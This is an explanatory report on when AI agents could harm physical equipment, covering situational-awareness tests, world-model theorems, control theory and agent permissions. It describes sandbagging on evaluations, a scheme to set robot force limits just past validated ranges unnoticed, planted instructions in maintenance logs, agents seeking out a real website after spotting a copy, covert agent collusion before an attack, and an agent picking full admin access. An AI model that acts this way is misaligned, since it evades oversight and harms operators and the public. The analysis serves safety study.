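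Neither case shows how likely this is to happen with AI. Neither company used a language model to make the change, and a company might not give a model that kind of access. The reviewers also picked these cases because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how many risky updates ordinary controls catch. Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose.

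### Why failing the awareness tests is weak evidence

Premise 2 is based on eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not complete its task unless it changed a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues count these as about three distinct tests.

They judge such evidence by asking whether the result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They give no numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective, but an example with invented numbers shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a model without awareness always fails, while a model with awareness fails each test half the time. If all eleven tests were independent, an aware model would fail every one with probability (1/2)¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. Eleven failures would then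 favour a lack of awareness as the explanation by about 2,000 to 1. With only three independent tests, the ratio would be 8 to 1.

An aware model might also fail the whole set for an unrelated reason, such as being bad at editing files. If the probability of that is *q*, and there are *n* independent tests, the ratio becomes

1 / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1/2)ⁿ].

If *q* is one in five and there are three tests, the ratio is about 3.3 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would then be about 77 per cent confident that the model lacked awareness. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*q*, which is 5 to 1 here. For comparison, the reviewers note that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. No known method can establish that by testing behaviour alone, even for conventional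 software.

A model might fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of situational awareness. The tests also require persistence and skill with tools. They measure what the model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it and takes no action. A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Sandbagging is especially a problem for a test of awareness, because a model needs some awareness to realise that failing would be useful. The problem is more pressing because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly recognise tests.

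Most of the tests also ran in a single session. An agent that runs a plant for six months may keep notes, read thousands of messages and learn which alarms the night shift ignores. A test that starts with no history and ends within an hour cannot detect awareness that builds up this way. The tests also ran on a Linux computer where the agent could often see its own code and settings, unlike many of the places where companies use agents.

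The reviewers judge that these failures moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably find and remove hidden constraints of this kind. They call the support weak for the claim that matters to a deployment decision, which is that the model lacks basic situational awareness in real use. Even that support was expected to extend only to the model's immediate successors, over about four months. The argument depends on models lacking situational awareness, but developers are working to increase it because it makes agents more useful.

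### What a scheming model has to know

Google DeepMind could reasonably reply to much of this that its argument concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Most of the paper refers to severe harm "via scheming". A faulty update that nobody intended is a counter-example only to the headline claim, which omits that restriction and reads as though the model could not cause severe harm by any route. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

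Premise 1 is plausible for scheming itself. A model can't deliberately hide something from its operators without some idea that they exist and might object, and it can't wait for a better opportunity unless it expects one. Barrett and colleagues also list situational awareness as likely to be necessary in their scenario of a misaligned model that weakens a company's safety systems so that a later model can exploit them.

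In one version of that scenario, a model that helps to develop robots sets their force limits 5 to 10 per cent above the range that engineers have validated. In a laboratory this looks like ordinary experimental variation, but the same limits may later go into robots that work in warehouses or hospitals. To do this on purpose, and choose an error small enough to go unnoticed, the model has to understand a good deal about who will check its work. A model without that understanding could set the same limits through an arithmetic error, and the robots would grip with the same force.

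A model can also act deliberately on false beliefs. According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions while explicitly reasoning that its environment is contrived. It tends to treat the environment as a puzzle that calls for unconventional methods, or as a simulation without consequences, rather than as a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly when it attacked a real stranger it believed was simulated. In such cases, the model's partial awareness makes harm more likely, because believing that something is artificial removes a reason for caution.

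### Which harms need awareness

The answer therefore depends on how the harm comes about.

| How the harm comes about | Does the model need situational awareness? |
|---|---|
| Accident: an agent with broad access sends a bad setting, and the usual checks miss it | No. The access and the failed checks are enough |
| Overreliance: staff hand over so much work that they no longer notice when something is wrong | No. The model could even be well aligned |
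| Misuse: a person asks a model for help in damaging a plant | Usually not. The person chooses the target and knows the situation |
| Planted command: an outsider hides an instruction in a maintenance log, and an agent reads it and obeys | No. The outsider needs to know about the agent, but the agent only has to follow the instruction |
| Deliberate scheme: a model pursues its own plan over weeks, avoids its monitors and adapts when people respond | Yes, though the deployment may supply much of it |

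An agent needs situational awareness when the people around it react and its plan has to change in response. If nothing changed, it could carry out a thousand harmful steps from a script without knowing anything about its situation, so length alone doesn't put a plan in the last row.

Two incidents from 2026 show what such adaptation can look like. The safety research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a research institute. The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised that it was a copy and went looking for the original (IT之家, a Chinese technology outlet, *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控*, 2026). An agent that could not tell the two apart would have had no reason to leave the copy. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair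 and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents communicated and cooperated covertly before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. To cooperate, an agent has to know at least that there are other agents and how to reach them. Neither incident involved physical equipment or came close to severe harm in the reviewers' sense.

Some cases are hard to classify because people disagree about what counts as awareness. In another of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher mistakenly gives an agent a privileged account and an open internet connection during a test. The agent lists everything it can reach, copies credentials and sets itself up on a computer outside the company. The reviewers class situational awareness as helpful here but not necessary. That is hard to accept if awareness includes knowing what one is connected to, because the agent's first step is to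 find that out. The classification makes more sense if awareness means self-knowledge, or knowing that one is in a test.

### Google's argument for its current models

Google no longer relies only on its most capable models being unable to do harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. In April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced this approach with a formal threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches the threshold when it is capable enough at stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

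The old argument still applies below that threshold. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google considers its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework still pairs situational awareness with skill at acting unnoticed, but it sets a lower bar for that skill, which now means the ability to get around basic oversight rather than to match the most skilled humans. It defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting. The agents that recognised the copy of Epoch AI's website and looked for the original showed some situational awareness by that definition.

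Once a model passes the threshold, Google has to argue that the model would not cause the harm, or that Google would stop it, rather than that the model is unable to cause it. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how good the company's defences are. It can accept the risk if its safeguards reduce the danger enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question.

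Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this broader approach. It assesses misuse separately from loss of control. Under loss of control, it checks the model against the capability thresholds, and also assesses the general risk and the model's alignment. An alignment assessment gives evidence about what the model tends to do, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

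The framework covers misuse, misalignment and the use of AI to speed up AI research, but not ordinary mistakes, which Google lists elsewhere as a separate category of risk. An agent with no harmful intent could therefore be below every threshold in the framework and still overheat a boiler by sending it a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

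## World models: how much an agent must be able to predict

An agent that sends a Fahrenheit value to a Celsius controller may know exactly what it is and where it is running, but still be wrong about how the boiler will respond. To bring equipment to a chosen state, an agent needs to predict what its commands will do, or to try something, measure what happens and correct. Researchers have proved theorems about how much prediction a capable agent needs and how far measurement can replace prediction.

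### Predicting the next state

The state of a system is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. For the office boiler, this might be the water temperature, the position of the gas valve and the weather outside. When an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the system moves to a new state *s′*. The transition function, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each possible new state. If the burner lights 98 times in 100 when the agent opens the valve, then *P* = 0.98 for the transition to a lit burner.

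A world model is an approximation of this function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires its error to stay within some limit for every transition. An agent that can predict one step ahead can predict further by starting each new prediction from the last predicted state, although the errors accumulate. An agent with a good world model can compare plans without touching the equipment.

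For a tiny system, the world model could be a table of probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested their ideas on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A table for it needs 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A plant with 100 on-off valves has about 10³⁰ combinations of valve positions, which is too many for a table, so a useful model of it has to rely on general rules, such as that water flows from high pressure to low.

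People also use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state, which may not predict how that state will change. A diagram on a control-room wall, for example, can show which valves are open but not what will happen if somebody closes one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), uses the term for something closer to the diagram, a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of entities. If researchers found an accurate map of an industrial plant inside a language model, they would still have to show that the model could predict how the plant's state changes.

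A video generator is a world model in the sense used here only if it accepts actions as input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn from recordings what usually comes next, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to an action. A passive model trained on film of boiler rooms might produce convincing steam, but it can't take "shut the feed valve" as an input. Even a generator that accepts actions predicts images, and an image of a pipe doesn't show the pressure inside.

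A language model can acquire a world model without anyone designing one because, as Zhu points out, its training text describes many actions and their consequences. If a maintenance log reads "closed valve 12, and the pressure rose", a model learning to predict the last words is learning to predict a physical result. If the log gives the result before the cause, the model learns to diagnose. As with site knowledge, though, the model can't learn from such text how a particular worn valve in a particular building will behave.

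Worden adds that a world model limited to physics would miss many consequences because they depend on what people do. For example, what happens to a tank after an alarm sounds depends partly on whether the operator goes to check it.

### Working out an agent's predictions from its choices

Developers can train an agent by adjusting its choices according to how well they turn out, without building a predictor. AI researchers had long disputed whether this "model-free" training could produce a general agent. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent which is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a world model, however its developers trained it.

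In the paper's setting, an agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as filling a tank, heating it and then draining it. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent can be imperfect, and its failure rate, *d*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

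The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which alternative it picks. Suppose a pump starts 70 per cent of the time when the agent presses a button, and an investigator wants to test whether the agent's choices reflect this. She tells the agent to press the button ten times and get *either* at most *r* starts *or* more than *r*, and its first action must commit it to one alternative. The chance of more than six starts is 65 per cent, but the chance of more than seven is only 38 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* = 6 and "at most *r*" when *r* = 7. The investigator can estimate from this switch that the pump starts about seven times in ten, without seeing the pump or asking the agent for a probability. She can repeat this for every state and action to recover the whole world model.

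An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because the two alternatives are almost equally good near the switching point and the wrong choice costs little. More trials make the estimate finer. If *P̂* is the recovered probability and *P* the true one, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))].

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.25 at a depth of 10, so the recovered probability might be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The limit falls to 0.075 at a depth of 100 and 0.024 at 1,000. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,000 still has an error of at most about 0.07.

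Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on random experience of the 20-state environment, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. The experiment shows that the method can work on agents that fail at some goals, but the environment was too small to show that anyone could apply the method to a refinery.

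An accurate world model is useful for any goal, including goals the agent never trained on. An agent that can bring a brewery's tanks to whatever temperatures the brewer asks for therefore contains much of the information needed to reach temperatures he would never ask for. But the theorem proves only that this information is present in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

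### Rare events

The error limit is least helpful for rare events. Suppose that quickly opening a valve cracks a pipe one time in a hundred, so *P* = 0.01. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 100, the limit is 0.015, so the recovered model could give a crack zero probability and still be within the limit.

The formula gives only the largest possible error, so it doesn't prove that a competent agent would ever be that wrong. The either-or goals show how one could be. A goal of depth 100 allows about 49 trials, because each trial uses two sub-goals. The pipe has a 61 per cent chance of never cracking in 49 trials, so "no cracks" is the right bet. An agent that treats cracks as impossible makes the same bet as a perfect agent, so nobody could tell the two apart using these goals. Other kinds of goal might reveal the difference.

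The limit falls below 0.01 only if the agent is competent at goals more than about 221 steps deep. Determining the probability to within a tenth of its true value would require competence at a depth of about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon need not have learned some low-probability transitions.

A plant owner therefore can't infer from months of smooth operation that an agent can foresee an accident that happens once in ten thousand valve movements. An agent that can't foresee the accident could also have trouble causing it deliberately.

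### Agents that pursue only the next result

At a depth of 1 the formula gives no limit, because the denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about "myopic" agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. They constructed an agent that always makes the best choice for such goals, but its choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1, so no procedure can recover even a rough world model from them.

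A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. If one button stops a pump 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the agent should press the first. It should press the same button if the figures are 3 and 2 per cent, so its choice shows only which button is more likely to work.

A myopic agent can do its job perfectly without a world model, though it might have one. A single step can be enough to affect the physical world, as when the malfunctioning agent tripped the pump. So an evaluation showing that an agent is poor at long-range prediction is little evidence that it can't do damage with one command.

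### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The original proof assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can observe the full state of its environment. But language models usually choose with some randomness, and no industrial plant has sensors that measure its full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

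The extension requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, so an investigator could learn nothing from an agent that did no better. If the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap is large enough, and the investigator can find the switching point by counting how often the agent picks each one. This gives a looser error limit, about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for an event that happens half the time, with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of about 100.

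Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal needs only two alternatives, and each alternative is a single sequence of sub-goals. For example, an investigator might ask the agent to choose between getting one start from one press and getting five failures from five presses. For agents that choose consistently, the error then shrinks faster as depth increases, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

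The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent would not need to know the hidden workings. The agent also has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it reaches the right state. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, as it would when stopping a tank from overflowing.

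### How a real plant differs

Even with this extension, the theorems describe a much tidier world than a dairy or a power station. A real plant violates several of their assumptions:

- Every state must be reachable from every other, but no command on a control screen will mend a burst pipe.
- Transition probabilities must stay the same, but filters clog, valves wear and new staff respond differently to alarms.
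- The state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, but a plant's records may omit the scale building up inside a heat exchanger.
- The number of states must be finite, whereas temperatures and pressures vary continuously, so anyone applying the theorem has to round them.
- The agent must be competent across a suitable range of deep goals, which developers have seldom tested on real equipment.

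The theorem's most serious omission is irreversible accidents, which are what safety engineers worry about most. The either-or goals involve returning to the same state and trying the same action many times, which is impossible if the action bursts a boiler. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about such transitions.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a vessel always rise together. An agent can reach any goal there by predicting that they will do so, without knowing which causes which. If an engineer then fits a relief valve that holds the pressure down, the agent needs to know whether the temperature will fall too.

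Richens and colleagues expect the demands on a general agent to be even greater in realistic environments, which are harder to model. Where nobody can learn a good model in advance, the agent will have to learn as it goes, and only as fast as the equipment responds.

### Using feedback instead of prediction

A thermostat can control a room's temperature with almost no ability to predict. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It contains no estimate of how long the room will take to warm up or what will happen if somebody opens a window. If somebody does open a window, the temperature falls and the heating comes on.

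Richens and colleagues trace the general idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot that keeps looking where it is going doesn't need an internal map, which might be wrong. A thermostat works this way, but its designer still had to know that the heater warms the room. If the same thermostat were connected to a cooler, it would switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold and make the room steadily colder. Feedback can replace knowledge of the size of an action's effect much more easily than knowledge of its direction.

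The thermostat is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem because it has only one goal, while the theorem is about agents that can achieve many. The two results also concern different kinds of decision. Cifuentes observes that in the either-or goals, the agent reasons only at the first step, when it commits to an alternative. Later feedback cannot help. A thermostat can soon reverse its last action. An agent therefore needs prediction most when it must choose before seeing the result and cannot undo the choice, as when it empties a tank of milk into a drain.

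Many industrial controllers combine the two methods. In model predictive control, which Zhu describes, the controller uses a world model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, takes a new reading and plans again. The model can be fairly crude because each new reading corrects the last prediction before errors build up.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. People often cite this "good regulator theorem" as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

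Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem proves much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible always responds to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then treat this set of responses as the model. By that standard, a rule that turns the heat on when a room is cold and off when it is warm is a model of the room, although nobody could use it to predict the temperature in ten minutes. Even a valve welded open would count as a model if leaving it open were the best policy in every state. This criticism seems right, so the theorem is little help in determining how much an agent must be able to predict.

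### What each bit of information is worth

Feedback can replace prediction only if the agent gets enough information back from the system. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A machine that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has three bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify its state. Steering a system means reducing this uncertainty, so that it ends up in the chosen state wherever it started.

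In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can help. Let *R*₀ be the largest reduction in uncertainty that a controller can achieve without observing the system, *I* the number of bits it learns about the system's state, and *R* the reduction it achieves with that information. Then

*R* ≤ *R*₀ + *I*.

Each bit a controller learns about a system's state lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one extra bit. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that *R*₀ is the largest reduction possible without observation across all initial spreads of states, since an observation changes the spread from which the controller starts.

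Suppose a light switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller in another room can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't know the switch's position, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after either choice. If the controller learns the position, which is one bit of information, it can make certain that the light is on by flipping the switch only when the switch is off.

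Now suppose the controller instead has a button marked "on", which turns the light on whatever the position of the switch. The controller needs no information about the switch, because *R*₀ is already one bit. Much industrial equipment is like this. The limit still applies to the office boiler, for instance, but the boiler's own controller obtains the necessary information, so an agent that sends "65 degrees" doesn't have to.

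Touchette and Lloyd's limit is a minimum requirement. A controller could have plenty of information and still fail because its heater is too small or its program uses the readings poorly.

### Systems that run away

In some systems, a small deviation grows unless something corrects it. A pole balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, and in some chemical reactors a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. Control theorists describe the simplest case with the equation

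*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ax*ₜ + *z*ₜ − *u*ₜ,

where *x* is the deviation from the target, *a* is the factor by which it grows at each step, *z* is a random disturbance and *u* is the correction. If *a* is 2, the deviation doubles at each step.

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system under control. Nair and Evans extended it to systems with random disturbances and imperfect measurements in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005). If a deviation grows by a factor of *a* each step, the average rate must exceed log₂ *a* bits per step, so a deviation that doubles each step requires more than one bit per step.

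To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies in a range 8 centimetres wide. One step later, the range has doubled to 16 centimetres. One bit, such as "left half" or "right half", cuts it back to 8, and the controller can then centre that range on the target. The bit exactly offsets the doubling, but each random disturbance widens the range a little more, and nothing reverses that widening.

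If a deviation grows by a factor of *a* at every step and the controller receives a message of fixed size each time, the smallest number of possible messages that can stabilize the system is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. A deviation that doubles needs three possible messages, which divide the 16 centimetres into pieces just over 5 centimetres wide and leave room for disturbances. A deviation that grows by any factor below two needs only two, or one bit.

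For most steps, that one bit indicates which side of the target the system is on, much like the signal in a thermostat. If no disturbance is larger than *B* and the deviation grows by a factor of *a* per step, the deviation eventually stays within *B*/(1 − *a*/2). With disturbances of up to 1 centimetre, this limit is 4 centimetres when *a* is 1.5 and 20 centimetres when *a* is 1.9, so the system remains under control but can swing much more widely.

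Occasional large shocks would make this simple scheme fail. Kostina and colleagues therefore use some messages, on a fixed schedule, to check whether the deviation is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches through rapidly widening ranges until it finds the deviation again.

This controller still depends on prediction, because it needs the value of *a* to choose the size of its corrections. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) examines the case where a controller has only an approximate model of its plant. The more uncertain the model, the more feedback the controller needs. It can even need more than it would if the plant were known to be the most unstable one in the range of possibilities. A better world model can therefore reduce the number of measurements an agent needs.

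Many systems are stable without control. An office with its heating off cools only until it reaches the outdoor temperature. The data-rate theorem sets no minimum rate of information for keeping such a system stable, and a controller that receives no information will at worst leave the office cold.

### The cost of a slow response

A language model operating equipment is usually limited more by time than by the amount of information it can read. A temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, given to one decimal place, can take about 1,000 values, or nearly 10 bits, and a model can read hundreds of such figures at once. But the equipment keeps running while the model produces its answer.

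If a deviation doubles every *T* seconds and the response takes *D* seconds, the deviation grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before the correction arrives. Suppose an agent needs five seconds to take in a reading and send a command. If the deviation doubles every half second, it grows 1,024-fold in that time, so a lean of 1 millimetre becomes more than a metre. By the data-rate theorem, the agent would need more than 10 bits for each correction, so the temperature reading above would fall just short. In practice, the equipment would probably have reached some physical limit by then. If the deviation doubles only once an hour, it grows by about 0.1 per cent in five seconds, and the agent has plenty of time to correct it.

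Delay can make an agent overcorrect, even in a system that doesn't run away. Someone using an unfamiliar shower might turn the tap towards hot, feel no change for a few seconds, turn it further, and then get scalded. An agent that raises a boiler's set point every time it finds the office still cold would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the agent must either wait for each change to take effect or predict the effect of the commands it has already sent.

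A slow model can run a fast plant if a faster local controller makes the rapid corrections. In the earlier example, the deviation doubles every half second. If a local controller corrects it every tenth of a second, it grows only about 15 per cent between corrections, so one bit per correction is enough to control it. The model can then take five seconds, or five minutes, to choose a new set point, because the controller keeps the process steady in the meantime. The model has to keep up only with changes that require a new set point, such as a change in the weather or a new production order.

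The model might also write the fast controller, as Claude did with the script that aligned a laser. The controller then runs at the speed of the computer, so the model's response time no longer matters.

This arrangement depends on the local controller working. If its sensor fails or its valve sticks, the model has to control the fast process itself and may not have time to do so. Owners can't rely on a model's slowness as a safeguard, because a slow model that can change set points can still move a fast process into a bad state.

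### Disturbing a system takes less

All these limits apply to steering. None of them sets a minimum for disturbing a system.

Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a chaotic system in which every available action spreads the possible states further apart. Without knowing the state, they wrote, a controller "merely acts as a perturbation to the system". Such a controller fails to stabilise the system, but the perturbation may be enough to harm anyone who depends on the system staying as it is.

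An agent may be able to disrupt an unstable system without sending a harmful command. If it floods the network with useless requests, the controller's readings can arrive too seldom to supply information at the rate the data-rate theorem requires, and the deviation then grows without correction. The agent needs no world model to do this and might do it by accident. A working interlock should shut the plant down before the deviation becomes dangerous.

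Some kinds of damage require continual correction. For example, an agent could ruin a particular batch by holding a vessel just below the temperature at which its interlock trips. To keep it there long enough, the agent must offset everything that pushes the temperature up or down. This takes a good world model, fast feedback, or a local controller that makes the corrections.

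## Tools, permissions and deployment settings: what access adds

Access determines which of a model's abilities can have a physical effect. An agent can't heat a vessel without a connection to the heater, even if it can predict exactly how the vessel will heat up. Access also gives a model much of its knowledge of the site, because tools usually come with descriptions of what they control.

### Affordances and permissions

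An affordance is a resource or opportunity in a system's surroundings that it can use to affect the world, such as a tool or a network connection. A permission authorises the system to use an affordance in a given way.

Suppose a leisure centre connects an agent to the valve that tops up its swimming pool. The connection can report the valve's position and move the valve, but the manager has set the agent's account to read-only. The agent has the affordance, because it has a working channel to the valve's motor, but it lacks permission to move the valve. Conversely, the manager might authorise the agent to open the drain valve as well, then discover that the drain valve can only be turned by hand. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but may not publish any, and point out that permission to publish is useless without access to the site.

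A permission is usually much easier to change than an affordance. Connecting the drain valve means fitting a motor, but anyone who controls the settings, which might include the agent, can unlock the top-up valve with one click. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific workflows whose agents may edit files in the user's project without asking. They always need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. The platform has three permission levels. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for riskier writes and for every workflow it submits. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

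A permission also needs a mechanism to enforce it, because a request in the prompt can't block an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that researchers strongly emphasize deterministic enforcement, in which a fixed rule decides each case the same way. The five commercial agents it examined had almost none.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

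*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, traces an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, meaning the outputs it actually produces. Behaviour depends on the system's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies to do one thing rather than another) and the affordances available to it. The earlier causes are the system's internal structure, the training that produced it, and people's decisions about training, security and deployment.

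Training might give a model the ability to work out a sensible chlorine dose for the pool. The leisure centre then connects the model to the dosing pump. The model's propensities affect whether it uses the pump when the water turns cloudy, and its behaviour is the command it sends. If the manager disconnects the pump, the model keeps its ability but can no longer dose the water directly.

Sharkey and colleagues, who were at Apollo Research, use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability:

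| Kind of capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everything the system could do, given any imaginable affordances | A model stored on a disk in a cupboard could run the pool if someone loaded and connected it |
| Contextual | What the system can do now, with the affordances it has | With read-only access, the model can report that the pool is at 24 degrees but can't warm it |
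| Reachable | What the system can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its present position | The model can email the manager, who would give it control of the heater if it asked |

In symbols, let *B*(*F*) be the set of things a system can do with affordances *F*, and let *F*₀ be the affordances it has now. Its contextual capabilities are *B*(*F*₀). Its reachable capabilities combine *B*(*F*) for every *F* it could obtain starting from *F*₀, and its absolute capabilities combine *B*(*F*) for every possible *F*. Therefore

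contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

Contextual capabilities are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can give the model its actual tools and see what it does with them. Reachable capabilities also depend on how people and other systems respond. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that can act only through a terminal researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. A less persuasive model at the same terminal would have the same affordances but fewer reachable capabilities.

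According to Sharkey and colleagues, giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. This holds for a connection alone, but a pump that comes with a manual can also increase absolute capabilities, because they count a system's standing instructions and reference documents as part of the system. They note that tools often come with prompts that teach the model to use them, and in their example, documentation for hacking software gives a system an ability that the model lacked. They recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, and that audit should cover any manual as well as the connection.

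### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, proposed reducing the risk of losing control of AI systems by managing their deployment context, affordances and permissions.

Deployment context covers both what a system is for and where it runs. An army might use one system to transliterate archive documents and another to help select targets. Both are in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues use that term for settings where a malfunction could cause severe harm and could spread before people have time to respond. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research. An agent with the same boiler tool could leave workers cold in an office or endanger patients in a hospital.

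The framework requires an owner to ask whether the agent needs each affordance for its task, and what else the agent could do with it. The owner should then grant the narrowest permissions that let the agent do the job. An agent that writes the pool's weekly water-quality report needs to read the sensors but doesn't need to control the dosing pump. If the manager later wants it to adjust the dose, she can limit it to small changes. Stix and colleagues want owners to repeat this exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

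The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a closely matching list: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions. For example, a system with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (its learned numbers), while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity. The report credits its list to existing research, so the match may not be independent support for the framework. It also treats a permissive deployment as only one of three conditions for losing control, along with sufficient capabilities and a harmful propensity.

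Stix and colleagues agree that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal". They set capabilities aside because researchers disagree about which ones a system would need to escape control, what smaller skills make up each one, and how much of each would be dangerous. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. They also have no agreed way to assess several moderate capabilities in combination.

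An owner can list an agent's tools and permissions without settling any of these disputes, so that is a good place to start. But judging how dangerous a tool is still requires some idea of what the model can do with it, since a tool that runs code is of little use to a model that can't program.

### When a model widens its own access

One objection to this framework is that a capable model might not stay within the access its owner chose. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may persuade people to give them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresees. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents went well beyond the access OpenAI had given them.

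An agent can also gain access without deceiving anyone, by asking the user for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When Claude stopped work of its own accord, 12 per cent of the time it was to request missing credentials or other access.

Sometimes the agent just chooses the broadest access available. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

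A list of tools and permissions covers only an agent's contextual capabilities. To estimate its reachable capabilities, its owner also has to judge how persuasive the model is, how well it can break into systems, and how readily staff hand out passwords. Limits on access are still useful against a capable model, because each extra step needed to get access could fail or alert someone.

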